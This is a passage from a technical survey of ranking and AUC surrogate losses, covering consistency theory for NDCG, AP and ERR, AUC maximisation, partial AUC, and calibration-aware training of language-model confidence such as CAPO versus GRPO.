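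Patel, Tolias and Matas (2024), in *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning*, used batches of about 4,000 images to train for recall@k, the share of relevant items that appear in the top k. This metric contains two layers of steps. One counts the items that score higher, and the other checks whether the resulting rank is within k. Each needs its own sigmoid:

smoothed recall@k = (1 / n⁺) × Σ σ((k − soft rank(i)) / τ₁), summed over the relevant items i

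The soft ranks use a temperature of 0.01, which suits cosine similarities, while τ₁ is 1 because it applies to ranks, which are counted in whole numbers. With k = 2 and the soft ranks from the four-item example at τ = 0.1, the smoothed recall is 0.38 and the true recall is 0.50. The outer sigmoid gives little gradient to items ranked far from k, so Patel and colleagues averaged the loss over k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to cover more ranks.

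Training a large network normally means storing its intermediate results for every image in the batch, and 4,000 images would exceed a graphics card's memory. Patel and colleagues adopted an earlier technique that processes each image twice. The first pass computes all the embeddings and discards the intermediate results. The embeddings are enough to compute the loss and its gradient with respect to each one. The second pass runs the network again on one image at a time and carries that image's gradient back to the weights. RankNet's λs are used in the same way, as gradients computed for each document's score and then carried back to the weights.

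They also enlarged the batch by blending pairs of images from the same class. Because a score is a product of two embeddings, the score of a blend is a weighted average of scores already computed, so the extra images add very little computation. This helped most on a dataset of cars whose 98 training classes limited the real batch to 392 images.

The recall loss beat Smooth-AP in most of their comparisons. But they generally ran Smooth-AP with its original batch size of 384, so the recall loss's larger batches may account for much of the difference.

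### One ranking for all queries

Averaging AP over queries also hides differences in score scale between queries. Suppose one query's match scores 0.9 and its non-match 0.7, while another query's match scores 0.5 and its non-match 0.3. Each query has an AP of 1, so mAP is 1. But no single threshold separates matches from non-matches, because the first query's non-match scores higher than the second query's match. A system that checks uploads for copied images needs such a threshold, since most uploads may have no match. Global average precision (gAP) puts every query–candidate pair into one list and computes AP once, which gives 0.833 in this example.

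In October 2026, *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* introduced gSAP, a smoothed version of gAP that applies the Smooth-AP formula to that combined list. This also changes the temperature trade-off, because in a batch of 1,000 product images, Smooth-AP compares each match with about 1,000 other scores, while gSAP compares it with about a million.

To isolate the effect, the researchers trained the same pretrained network on one fixed batch for 20 updates, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.0001. They counted a comparison as usable if the two scores differed by less than 4τ. At the start, about 50% of comparisons were usable at the highest temperature and 0.04% at the lowest, for both losses. At τ = 0.0001, Smooth-AP had fewer than one usable comparison per match, and training stalled. gSAP still had more than 150 per match, and reached the same mAP and gAP as at τ = 0.01 and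 0.001. Training evidently depends on the number of pairs close enough to provide a gradient, which depends on the size of the comparison set as well as on τ. A high temperature still hurt both losses, because neither followed its metric closely at τ = 0.1.

The researchers then trained the network fully on two standard datasets, one of products and one of plants and animals (iNaturalist), and tested it on classes left out of training. All figures are percentages.

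| Test result | Products, Smooth-AP | Products, gSAP | iNaturalist, Smooth-AP | iNaturalist, gSAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 72.9 | 72.9 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| gAP | 57.0 | 58.9 | 27.8 | 31.6 |
| Matches found at 90% precision, one threshold | 18.7 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

Scores became more comparable between queries, which is where the loss differs, while ranking within each query hardly changed. Matches found on iNaturalist increased fourfold, but from a very low base, and 97% of matches were still missed at that precision. Multi-Similarity, a pairwise loss, reached a gAP of 29.9 on iNaturalist, higher than Smooth-AP, so closely approximating the per-query metric gave no advantage on the global one. The recall@k loss came within 0.3 points of Smooth-AP on the share of correct top results in both datasets, which supports the suspicion that batch size explained much of the recall@k loss's earlier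 lead.

Smooth-AP and gSAP differ most clearly when some queries have no match. On a collection of museum artworks, both losses gave a gAP of 73.0 when every query had a match. Adding queries without a match reduced gAP to 58.3 with Smooth-AP and 62.8 with gSAP.

gSAP uses a lot of memory because the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size. Nearly all of these pairs are non-matches with low scores, which have little effect on gAP, so *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* proposes dropping most of them. The paper tests this on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With batches of 2,304, gAP on one captioning benchmark was 18.7 after training with CLIP's usual loss and 21.4 with gSAP. Dropping the lowest-scoring 95% of non-matches reduced the gSAP result to 20.7, but the memory saved allowed batches of 4,096, which raised it to 22.3.

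## What theory says about surrogate losses, 2006–2025

Theorists have settled which common ranking metrics have consistent surrogate losses, which leave no statistical gap. NDCG has many simple ones, but AP and expected reciprocal rank (ERR), the metric used in the Yahoo challenge, have no convex ones.

A loss is convex in the scores if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The RankNet and RankSVM losses are convex, but smoothed NDCG is not. Training with a convex loss cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not a global minimum, at least when the scores depend linearly on the weights.

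### Consistency and calibration

Let L(f) be the average loss of a scoring function f over the whole data distribution, and M(f) its average metric. The loss is consistent for the metric if, for every data distribution and every sequence of scoring functions f₁, f₂, and so on,

L(fₖ) → the lowest L of any function implies M(fₖ) → the highest M of any function

This definition assumes unlimited data, because the averages cover the whole distribution. It also allows f to be any function, so the scores for one input don't constrain the scores for another. Consistency therefore concerns only the statistical gap, and only when the model is flexible enough to represent the best scorer.

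Because each input can have its own scores, one can check a loss one input at a time. This check is called calibration, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked it out for binary classification in 2006. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, restate their definition and extend it to ranking. Suppose an input is positive with probability p, and the sign of its score s is the prediction. With a loss φ that depends on the margin, the expected loss is

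C(s) = p · φ(s) + (1 − p) · φ(−s)

The loss is calibrated if, for every p other than 1/2, scores on the wrong side of zero can't bring C(s) arbitrarily close to its lowest value. Take p = 0.7. The expected logistic loss has its minimum of 0.611 at s = 0.847, and no score of zero or below brings it under 0.693, so the logistic loss meets the condition at this p. The older perceptron loss, max(0, −m), is not calibrated, because its expected value is lowest at s = 0 and slightly negative scores come arbitrarily close to that minimum. For convex losses, it is enough to check whether φ has a negative slope at a margin of zero, a shortcut that Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, quote from the 2006 work. The perceptron loss fails this check because it has a corner there.

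Ramaswamy and Agarwal proved that calibration and consistency are equivalent when there are finitely many possible labels and predictions. For ranking, the input is a query with its list of items, and the scores are wrong unless they put the items in an optimal order. Many common convex losses satisfy the corresponding condition for AUC.

The difficulty for ranking is that the same query can get different labels, because users may want different things and judges disagree. The best ranking is then a compromise that depends on the metric. If every query had fixed labels, sorting by relevance would maximise NDCG, AP and ERR at once.

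### NDCG: normalise, then average

In the earlier regression example, item E always has relevance 1, while F has relevance 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, and regression on these grades wrongly put F first. Fitting the scores to NDCG's gains, 2^rel − 1, gives the same wrong order. Dividing each gain by the ideal DCG, the largest DCG that any ordering could reach, corrects it:

| Target for the scores | F relevant | F irrelevant | Average |
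|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain of F | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Gain of E / ideal DCG | 0.131 | 1 | 0.566 |
| Gain of F / ideal DCG | 0.917 | 0 | 0.459 |

The reason is visible in the formula for expected NDCG:

Expected NDCG = Σ (discount at item i's rank) × (average of item i's gain / ideal DCG)

The best ranking sorts items by average normalised gain, because this puts the largest averages at the ranks with the largest discount factors. Gains must be divided by the ideal DCG before averaging, since the ideal DCG changes with the labels, from 7.631 when F is relevant to 1 when it isn't. Putting F first when it is irrelevant lowers NDCG by 0.369, and putting E first when F is relevant lowers it by 0.290, but in DCG the second mistake is six times as large as the first. Squared error is therefore consistent for DCG when applied to raw gains and for NDCG when applied to normalised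 gains.

Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, characterised the losses that are consistent for NDCG and found that several common ones are not. Chaudhuri and Tewari (2016), in *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback*, name three inconsistent losses: the form of squared error used in an earlier DCG method, the RankSVM hinge loss, and the cross-entropy loss of ListNet, a method that compares whole lists. Ravikumar and colleagues also showed how to repair inconsistent losses, and the repairs improved ranking in their experiments on real data.

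According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the result, under a slightly stronger definition of consistency, every consistent loss for NDCG must be a Bregman distance, a family that includes squared error and relative entropy. For every loss in this family, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average of the possible targets, the same average that appears in the formula for expected NDCG.

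Pairwise losses can also be consistent for NDCG if the comparisons are weighted correctly. Duchi and colleagues describe a loss that compares each item with every other and weights the comparisons by the item's normalised gain. Plain RankNet leaves E and F tied because it has equally many comparisons in each direction. The weighted loss puts E ahead by log(0.566/0.459), or 0.21. LambdaRank's swap weights, 0.369 and 0.290, also put E ahead, although this two-item calculation doesn't establish consistency for longer lists. Bruch later proposed a convex cross-entropy loss that bounds NDCG and is consistent with it in common retrieval settings (*An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, 2019).

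### Why no convex loss works for AP or ERR

The next example combines an ambiguous search query with a calculation from *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, 2012). Of every 13 people who search for "jaguar", 8 want the car and 5 want the animal. Two pages are about the car and one is about the animal. Anyone who wants the car finds both car pages relevant. The ERR calculation uses a 50% chance that a relevant page satisfies the searcher. The table gives the expected value of each metric.

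| Ranking | DCG | NDCG | AP | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, car, animal | 1.196 | 0.808 | 0.744 | 0.449 |
| Car, animal, car | 1.166 | 0.809 | 0.705 | 0.455 |
| Animal, car, car | 1.081 | 0.811 | 0.744 | 0.397 |

ERR favours variety, because a second car page is of little use to someone whom the first has satisfied. AP favours keeping the car pages together, and is indifferent to whether they come before or after the animal. The proof that no convex loss is calibrated for ERR needs only this one query:

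1. There are two best rankings. Both have the animal in the middle, and they differ in which car page comes first.
2. A tiny change in the label probabilities can make either one the only best ranking. A calibrated loss must therefore have scores in each of these two orders that bring it close to its minimum.
3. On a straight line between two sets of scores, a convex loss is never higher than at the worse end. Every set of scores on the line is therefore also close to the minimum.
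4. The first car page is ahead at one end of the line and behind at the other, so the two car pages tie somewhere in between. Halfway between the scores (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), for instance, all three pages score 1.
5. No scores that tie the car pages give a best ranking. Both pages end up above the animal, with an ERR of 0.449, or below it, with 0.397, or all three pages tie and a random order averages 0.434.

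So the loss is almost minimal at scores that don't maximise ERR, which contradicts calibration. The same argument works for AP, with a tie between the animal page and one of the car pages. The AP example works only when the split is exactly 5 to 8, while the ERR example works whenever between a third and a half of searchers want the animal.

The proof requires only that the loss be convex, so it also covers convex upper bounds that researchers designed for AP. Calauzènes and colleagues add that most entrants in the Yahoo challenge used convex losses that are not calibrated for ERR. The lack of calibration may do only modest harm in practice, since the regression baseline scored nearly as well as the winner, though nobody knows what a consistent method would have scored.

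ERR also has an important exception. Duchi and colleagues showed that if items' relevances are independent given the query, the best ranking sorts items by their average chance of satisfying the user. Regression can learn those averages. The jaguar query doesn't meet this condition because its car pages are relevant to the same people.

### Pairwise disagreement

When the labels are preference pairs, the natural metric is pairwise disagreement, the weighted count of pairs ranked in the wrong order. If the set of pairs is fixed and all pairs have equal weight, minimising this count maximises preference agreement.

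Averaged preferences can form a cycle. Suppose 20% of judgments rank three items A, B, C, and the other 80% say only that C beats A. The average then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two rankings, B, C, A and C, A, B, have the same lowest disagreement with the judgments. As with ERR, a straight line between the scores for these rankings passes through tied scores, which have higher disagreement. Calauzènes and colleagues used such a case to prove that no convex loss is calibrated for this disagreement metric.

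Duchi and colleagues had already shown that finding the best ranking under pairwise disagreement is NP-hard. Minimising a consistent loss efficiently would therefore solve this problem efficiently, which almost all computer scientists believe is impossible.

They also proved that convex pairwise losses can fail even when the preferences contain no cycles and reinforce each other. Suppose that in every 104 comparisons, A beats C 52 times and loses 48 times, B beats C all 3 times, and A beats B in their only comparison. The order A, B, C gets 48 comparisons wrong, the fewest possible. RankNet's loss is lowest at scores of about 0.11 for A, 1.13 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first and gets 49 wrong. The metric depends on each pair's net wins, but the loss also depends on how lopsided the results are. A's near-even record against C keeps their scores close, while B's unbeaten record against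 C pushes B's score up.

*Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* (2012) disputes how much follows from this finding, given how well pairwise methods work in practice. It argues that the finding depends on what is assumed about the data, and proposes a different assumption. To make consistency achievable, Duchi and colleagues propose combining many people's partial preferences for the same query into fuller data, such as a relevance score for each item, before applying a loss. This requires several judgments per query.

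### Learning more than one number per item

These impossibility results all assume that the model gives each item one score and sorts by score. Ramaswamy and Agarwal instead let the model turn its outputs into a ranking in any way, and asked how many outputs it would need. They call the smallest number that allows a calibrated convex loss the convex calibration dimension.

For a list of r items, r numbers are enough for NDCG, but pairwise disagreement needs at least r(r − 1)/2 − 2, which is 4,948 for a list of 100. In effect, the model has to estimate the average preference for every pair of items. The number needed for AP also grows with the square of the list's length.

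Learning that many numbers closes the statistical gap for AP but creates a computational problem. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018) point out in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* that turning the numbers into a ranking requires solving a quadratic assignment problem, and most such problems are NP-hard.

### Non-convex losses and their local minima

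Smoothed metrics are not convex, so the proof for ERR doesn't apply to them. *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) describes a smooth loss that is calibrated for all the metrics discussed here. It adds random noise to every score, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), and averages the metric over the resulting rankings.

This works because the average over rankings can't exceed the value of the best ranking, and it gets as close as one likes when the scores are in the best order and far enough apart that the noise rarely changes that order. If the scores are in a worse order, that order is the most probable of the n! rankings, so it has a probability of at least 1/n! and keeps the average below the best value. For ten items, 1/n! is about one in 3.6 million, so the difference in the loss that guarantees calibration may be tiny.

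Non-convex smoothing can therefore remove the statistical gap for AP and ERR, but it leaves an optimisation gap. Calauzènes and Usunier proved that if a metric can't be optimised by regression, any calibrated loss for it with bounded values and slopes has bad local valleys for a non-negligible set of data distributions. A bad local valley is a region of scores that training can't leave without first increasing the loss, and in which the loss never reaches its true minimum.

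In the jaguar example, two rankings tie for the best ERR, but getting from one to the other by swapping neighbouring results means passing through a ranking with an ERR of 0.449 or less. If slightly more people found the first car page useful, one of the two rankings would be worse than the other, yet no single swap would improve it. This can't happen with NDCG, because swapping neighbours can always turn a ranking into the best one without lowering expected NDCG along the way.

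Calauzènes and Usunier drew label distributions uniformly at random to see how common inferior local optima are. With eight items, nearly 70% of the distributions gave ERR more than one local optimum, and some gave it 23. With four items, a quarter of the inferior optima were worse than the best by more than 10% of the range between the best and worst values. Gradient descent on the Gumbel-smoothed loss also got stuck in some runs, even with starting scores near zero, the setting that worked best. Random distributions are probably more varied than real search labels, so these figures don't show how often the problem would occur in a search engine.

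The best scores can also be discontinuous. Suppose people's preference shifts gradually from the first car page to the second as some feature of the query changes, such as the time of day. At some point the best ranking under ERR switches from one with the first car page on top to one with the second on top. If the scores varied continuously, the two pages would have to tie on the way, and tied scores are never best, so the scores must jump even though the data change smoothly. A neural network computes a continuous function and can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. Calauzènes and Usunier proved that, for some distributions, the slope must grow without limit for the loss to approach its minimum. On those distributions, a model with limited slope therefore has a statistical gap even if the loss is consistent in the classical sense.

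Calauzènes and Usunier also proved that if any convex loss of the scores is calibrated for a metric, so is squared error with a suitable target for each item. One such target is the average value of the metric over all rankings that put the item first. They concluded that a sophisticated convex loss is worth using only if it can learn from less data, which would show up as a smaller generalisation gap.

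### Weaker guarantees

Consistency requires success on every possible data distribution, but some researchers have studied what holds when the distribution is restricted. Ravikumar and colleagues obtained stronger results for NDCG under a "low noise" or "large margin" condition on the labels. For AP, Struminsky and colleagues summarise a 2013 result that a squared loss with one score per item is consistent under a low-noise condition. They object that such conditions are usually impossible to verify on real data because they concern the probabilities of different labels for the same input.

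Struminsky and colleagues instead measured how inconsistent a loss is. They studied a convex squared loss for AP, using a model that learns one score per item and ranks items by sorting the scores. For lists of five items, a model that minimises this loss is guaranteed an expected AP within about 0.08 of the best possible, whatever the data distribution. This bound grows with the length of the list, so the guarantee is of little use for long search results. However, their analysis also suggests that an inconsistent loss can reach moderate accuracy in fewer training steps than a consistent one.

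Recommender systems often choose from millions of items, which makes the standard softmax loss slow. This loss is the negative logarithm of the chosen item's share of the total of e^s over all N items. Pu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, replaced it with a quadratic approximation around scores of zero. Their simpler version, for a chosen item y, is

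−s_y + (1/2N) × Σ (sⱼ + 1)², summed over all items j

Quadratic losses can be minimized quickly by alternating between solving exactly for the user parameters and for the item parameters. In tests on recommendation and link prediction, this training converged much faster than training with softmax, and ranking quality was similar or better.

The paper's theorem bounds how far the metric falls below its best value by a constant times the square root of the loss's excess over its minimum, so it also applies when training stops before reaching that minimum. For ordinary squared error on four items, a loss 0.01 above its minimum guarantees a DCG within 0.19 of the best. Halving that guaranteed margin requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

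Despite the paper's title, the theorem is about DCG with yes-or-no labels. For the jaguar query, which has such labels, DCG is highest with the car pages first and NDCG is highest with the animal first, so consistency for one doesn't imply consistency for the other. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the best possible scorer, but Pu and colleagues apply the loss to matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item with a short list of numbers and generally can't represent every pattern of preferences. They also warn that unequal weights for positive and negative items may break the guarantee, and the sampled-softmax version of their loss uses unequal weights.

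## Training for AUC, 2003–2026

AUC is easier to train for than AP or ERR because several simple convex losses are consistent with it. It is most useful when positives are rare, where accuracy can mislead. If 1% of scans show a tumour, a classifier that gives every scan the same score and calls them all healthy is 99% accurate, but its AUC is only 0.50.

AUC is the average of the step function H(m) over all positive–negative pairs, where the margin m is the positive's score minus the negative's. Training replaces H(m) with a loss φ(m) and minimises the average. Yang and Ying (*AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI*, 2022) trace this line of work to 1999 and say that a 2003 paper by Yan and others was probably the first to use gradient descent for it. Also in 2003, Cortes and Mohri showed that maximising accuracy doesn't necessarily maximise AUC.

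### Choosing the pairwise loss

The usual losses differ mainly in how strongly they push on pairs that are badly wrong or already right. In this table, the push is the negative of the loss's slope, so a positive number means the loss acts to widen the margin.

| Loss | φ(m) | Push at m = −2 | At m = 0 | At m = 2 | Consistent with AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 6 | 2 | −2 | Yes |
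| Exponential | e^(−m) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, proved that a pairwise loss is consistent with AUC if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic and exponential losses meet these conditions. Gao and Zhou also proved that the hinge loss, which is not differentiable at a margin of m = 1, and the absolute loss, |1 − m|, are inconsistent. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, although Yang and Ying call them necessary. Squared loss is consistent even though it increases beyond a margin of 1, which breaks the non-increasing condition. Setting the derivative of the expected squared loss to zero gives each item a score that increases with its chance of being positive,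 and ranking items in that order maximises AUC.

A small example that fits Gao and Zhou's proof shows how the hinge loss fails. Suppose the data contain three equally common kinds of item, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 of being positive. Ranking them by probability gives the best possible AUC, 0.636. For any two kinds alone, the hinge loss is lowest when the likelier one scores exactly 1 higher, which ranks them correctly, but three scores can't all be 1 apart. The table compares two sets of scores, with each pair's loss weighted by how often each item is positive while the other is negative.

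| Scores | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1.02 |

Separating the two lower kinds lowers the hinge loss on their own pair by 0.10 but raises it on the pair with the widest gap by 0.12. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the two kinds the same score, and AUC drops to 0.613. Each pair passes the calibration check on its own, so passing that check does not guarantee that minimizing the loss maximizes AUC.

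The logistic loss avoids the conflict because scoring each item by its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), minimises the loss on all three pairs at once. The scores here are −0.85, −0.41 and 0.41. The same loss failed in Duchi and colleagues' example because the preferences there didn't come from a single probability for each item.

The hinge loss can fail only when labels are noisy. Gao and Zhou proved that if each item always has the same label, the shortfall in AUC is at most the hinge loss's excess over its minimum. Rounding off the hinge's corner, even slightly, or squaring the hinge makes it consistent with noisy labels too. For the logistic loss, the shortfall is at most twice the square root of the excess loss. An excess of 0.01 guarantees an AUC within 0.20 of the best, or within 0.014 if the labels have no noise.

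Gao and Zhou also proved that the exponential loss, applied to one item at a time, is consistent with AUC, and they cite earlier work showing the same for the per-item logistic loss, which is the ordinary cross-entropy used in classification. Pairwise training would therefore be unnecessary with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Any advantage it has must arise because data or models are limited, or because it makes optimisation easier.

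Wu, Li and Yin (2023), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Macro-AUC in Multi-label Learning*, found that the pairwise loss may have an advantage when data is limited. They bounded the AUC error on new data for tasks with several labels per item. The bound for the ordinary per-item loss has an extra factor of 1/τ, where τ is the share of the rarer class for the most imbalanced label. If 1% of items are positive for that label, the factor is 100. But reweighting the per-item loss so that positives and negatives count equally gives nearly the same bound as the pairwise loss, with much less computation. These bounds are only upper limits on the error, though the paper's experiments agreed with them.

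### Removing the pairs

The number of pairs is n⁺ × n⁻. The chest X-ray dataset CheXpert has 224,316 training images, and about 20% are positive for a typical disease in its competition, which makes roughly 8 billion pairs per disease. Early shortcuts included matching each negative with a single positive and comparing each new item with a stored sample of old ones. Forming pairs only within a batch works poorly when positives are rare. If 1% of items are positive, 72% of random batches of 32 contain no positives and therefore no pairs.

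Ying, Wen and Lyu found in 2016 that squared loss doesn't need pairs at all. Let a be the mean score of the positives and b the mean score of the negatives. The derivation has three steps:

1. Write each score as its class mean plus a deviation, and expand the square. The deviations average to zero within each class, so the cross terms vanish:

   average of (1 − m)² = variance of positive scores + variance of negative scores + (1 − a + b)²

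2. A variance is the smallest possible average squared distance from a single number. Training can therefore treat a and b as two extra adjustable numbers and minimise over them, without computing the means first.

3. The last term squares a difference of means, so it doesn't split into one part per item. But x² is the largest value of 2αx − α² over all α, reached at α = x. This form contains the means only to the first power, so it does split.

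The result is a problem that minimises over the network's weights, a and b, and maximises over α:

average over positives of [(s − a)² − 2αs] + average over negatives of [(s − b)² + 2αs] + 2α − α²

In the four-item example, the positives A and C score 0.5 and 0.4, and the negatives B and D score 0.8 and 0.1. Both classes have a mean of 0.45, the variances are 0.0025 for the positives and 0.1225 for the negatives, and the last term in step 1 is 1. The total, 1.125, is also the average squared loss over the four pairs. Each training step now needs only individual items and three extra numbers, so the computation per step grows linearly with batch size.

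This makes the optimisation problem harder, since training has to minimise over some variables while maximising over another. Much of the research since then has sought reliable ways to do this for deep networks, but the gains from better optimisation carry over only partly to new data. *Adaptive Algorithms with Sharp Convergence Rates for Stochastic Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) tested a new method on a small Transformer that classified text with few positive examples. The method's training AUC was 20% higher than that of the best competing method, but its test AUC was only 2% higher.

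### Easy data, noisy data and the margin loss

Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization*, identified two faults in squared loss. The first is that it penalizes easy data. A pair with a margin of 2 has the same loss as a tied pair, so training pushes its scores closer together. In their one-dimensional example, a single training step lowers the score of a correctly classified positive from 1 to 0.9.

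Squared loss is also sensitive to wrong labels, especially when the model confidently ranks a mislabelled pair in the correct order. If the model correctly separates two items by 3 but both labels are wrong, the recorded margin is −3. The gradient with respect to the margin then has magnitude 8, four times its magnitude for a tied pair. With logistic loss, that magnitude never exceeds 1.

Their margin loss keeps the two variances but replaces the last term with max(0, c − a + b)², where c is an adjustable margin. Once the class means are more than c apart, this term is zero and doesn't pull them back together. The min-max form changes only in the constant c and the constraint α ≥ 0. A smaller c also reduces the effect of mislabelled items.

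The variance terms still pull a positive with an unusually high score down towards its class mean, so the effect on easy data is smaller but not gone. If a model can rescale its scores freely, the margin loss has the same minimum as squared loss with the same c, because shrinking the scores would improve any solution whose means were further apart than c. In that case, the rule on α must help by changing the path training takes. In a test with added easy and mislabelled images, α fell sharply early in training without the rule, while training with the rule was faster and reached a higher AUC. Yuan and colleagues also normalised the scores in each batch on their benchmarks, which restricts rescaling and gives c more influence.

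They then compared losses on medical images. The table below shows test AUCs for single networks. Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy examples.

| Task | Positives in training | Cross-entropy | Focal | Squared AUC loss | Margin AUC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 7.1% | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| Mammograms | 13% | 0.939 | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.954 |
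| Tumour tissue | 1% | 0.839 | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.890 |

The gain over cross-entropy is largest for tumour tissue, where Yuan and colleagues had removed most of the positives to create the imbalance. The comparison somewhat favours AUC training, because those networks started from ones already trained with cross-entropy and so had more training in total. Yuan and colleagues also didn't report results for cross-entropy with fully balanced classes, which would probably be a stronger baseline under Wu and colleagues' theory.

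Their best-known result is first place in the CheXpert competition in August 2020, with a mean AUC of 0.9305 over five diseases. The runner-up, trained with cross-entropy, had 0.9299. Because the test images came from only 500 patients, that difference is weak evidence that their loss works better than cross-entropy. An earlier entry trained with squared AUC loss had reached 0.922. In a melanoma competition, their combination of ten models came 33rd of 3,314 teams, with an AUC of 0.9438 against the winner's 0.9490.

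The harder tasks required initial training with cross-entropy. Yuan and colleagues suspected that networks trained for AUC from the start learn poorer image features, and Yang and Ying list the reason as an open question.

### Partial AUC

AUC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking, but many systems use only the top of it. *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of malware detection, where flagging many harmless files is unacceptable no matter how much malware the detector catches.

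Suppose a detector may flag at most 1% of harmless files. Detector X scores 2% of harmless files above all the malware and the other 98% below it. Detector Y scores 90% of the malware above every harmless file and the other 10% below them all. X has the higher AUC, 0.98 against 0.90. But X can't catch any malware within the limit, because it would have to flag 2% of harmless files first, while Y catches 90% with no false alarms.

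Partial AUC measures this region. The one-way version computes AUC on all the positives but only the highest-scoring share β of the negatives. With β = 0.01, X scores 0 and Y scores 0.90. The two-way version also limits the positives to the lowest-scoring ones, for uses that require a high detection rate as well.

Training for it adds another sorting problem, since the set of highest-scoring negatives changes with the model. Selecting them within each batch gives a biased estimate. A way around sorting is to learn the cutoff. The average of the largest share β of some values v is the minimum, over a single number t, of

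t + (1/β) × average of max(0, v − t)

For the values 4, 3, 1 and 0 with β = 0.5, the minimum is 3.5, the average of the top two. Jiang and colleagues combine a learned cutoff with the min-max form of squared loss, so their method needs neither sorting nor pairs. One version has an approximation error that shrinks as a smoothness setting grows, and the other removes the error but needs extra variables. Both replace the step function with squared loss, so the loss still differs from the metric even without this error.

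A narrow region also leaves less data to learn from. Jiang and colleagues' bound on the generalisation gap includes a term proportional to 1/(βn⁻), so at β = 0.01 a million negatives count for about as much as 10,000. The exact shape of the pairwise loss may matter less, since *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) reports similar results with the sigmoid and logistic losses.

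### Confidence in language models

AUC also measures whether a language model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Developers often train models for mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a question and training makes the correct ones more probable. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and raises or lowers the response's probability according to the difference.

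GRPO tends to raise accuracy without making confidence more informative. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models trained with GRPO were on average 3% more accurate than models trained directly on correct answers, but most of the GRPO models' confidence values stayed close to 1. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable, while training on correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence.

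Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found that accuracy rose and AUC fell during GRPO training, and traced the problem to the loss. They measured confidence as the average log-probability of a response's tokens, and computed AUC over correct and incorrect responses to the same question. They showed that GRPO's gradient is approximately that of a pairwise AUC loss with φ(m) = −m. This loss has the same slope everywhere, so it pushes equally on well-ordered and badly ordered pairs. It is also inconsistent, since doubling every margin lowers the average loss without changing the order of the responses.

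Inconsistency means only that AUC isn't guaranteed to improve, so it doesn't explain why AUC fell. Wang, Lou and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting on easy questions, which makes the model more confident in both right and wrong responses.

Their method, CAPO, uses the logistic loss with a temperature τ instead. Suppose two correct responses have confidences of −0.1 and −0.5, and two wrong ones have −0.2 and −0.6. GRPO pushes both correct responses up by 0.5. With τ = 0.5, CAPO pushes the more confident correct response up by 0.72 and the less confident one by 1.10, and it pushes the more confident wrong response down harder than the other. CAPO also leaves out correct responses to which the original model gave a very low probability, since these are often lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which the original model gave a very high probability, since these are often nearly right.

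Wang, Lou and colleagues trained two mathematics models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 problems. They compared CAPO with GRPO, its variant GSPO, and three methods meant to correct GRPO's overconfidence (CoDaPO, CDE and SimKO). On AIME 2025, a competition test, CAPO raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.78 for the smaller model and from 0.54, barely above chance, to 0.79 for the larger. CAPO had higher AUC than GRPO and GSPO on all six test sets, and its accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. SimKO lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on one test.

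Better confidence estimates also helped choose between answers. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and the procedure picked the final answer with the largest total confidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 and 2025 combined.

| Model | CAPO | GRPO | GSPO | CoDaPO | CDE | SimKO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25.3 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
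| 7 billion | 38.3 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 23.3 |

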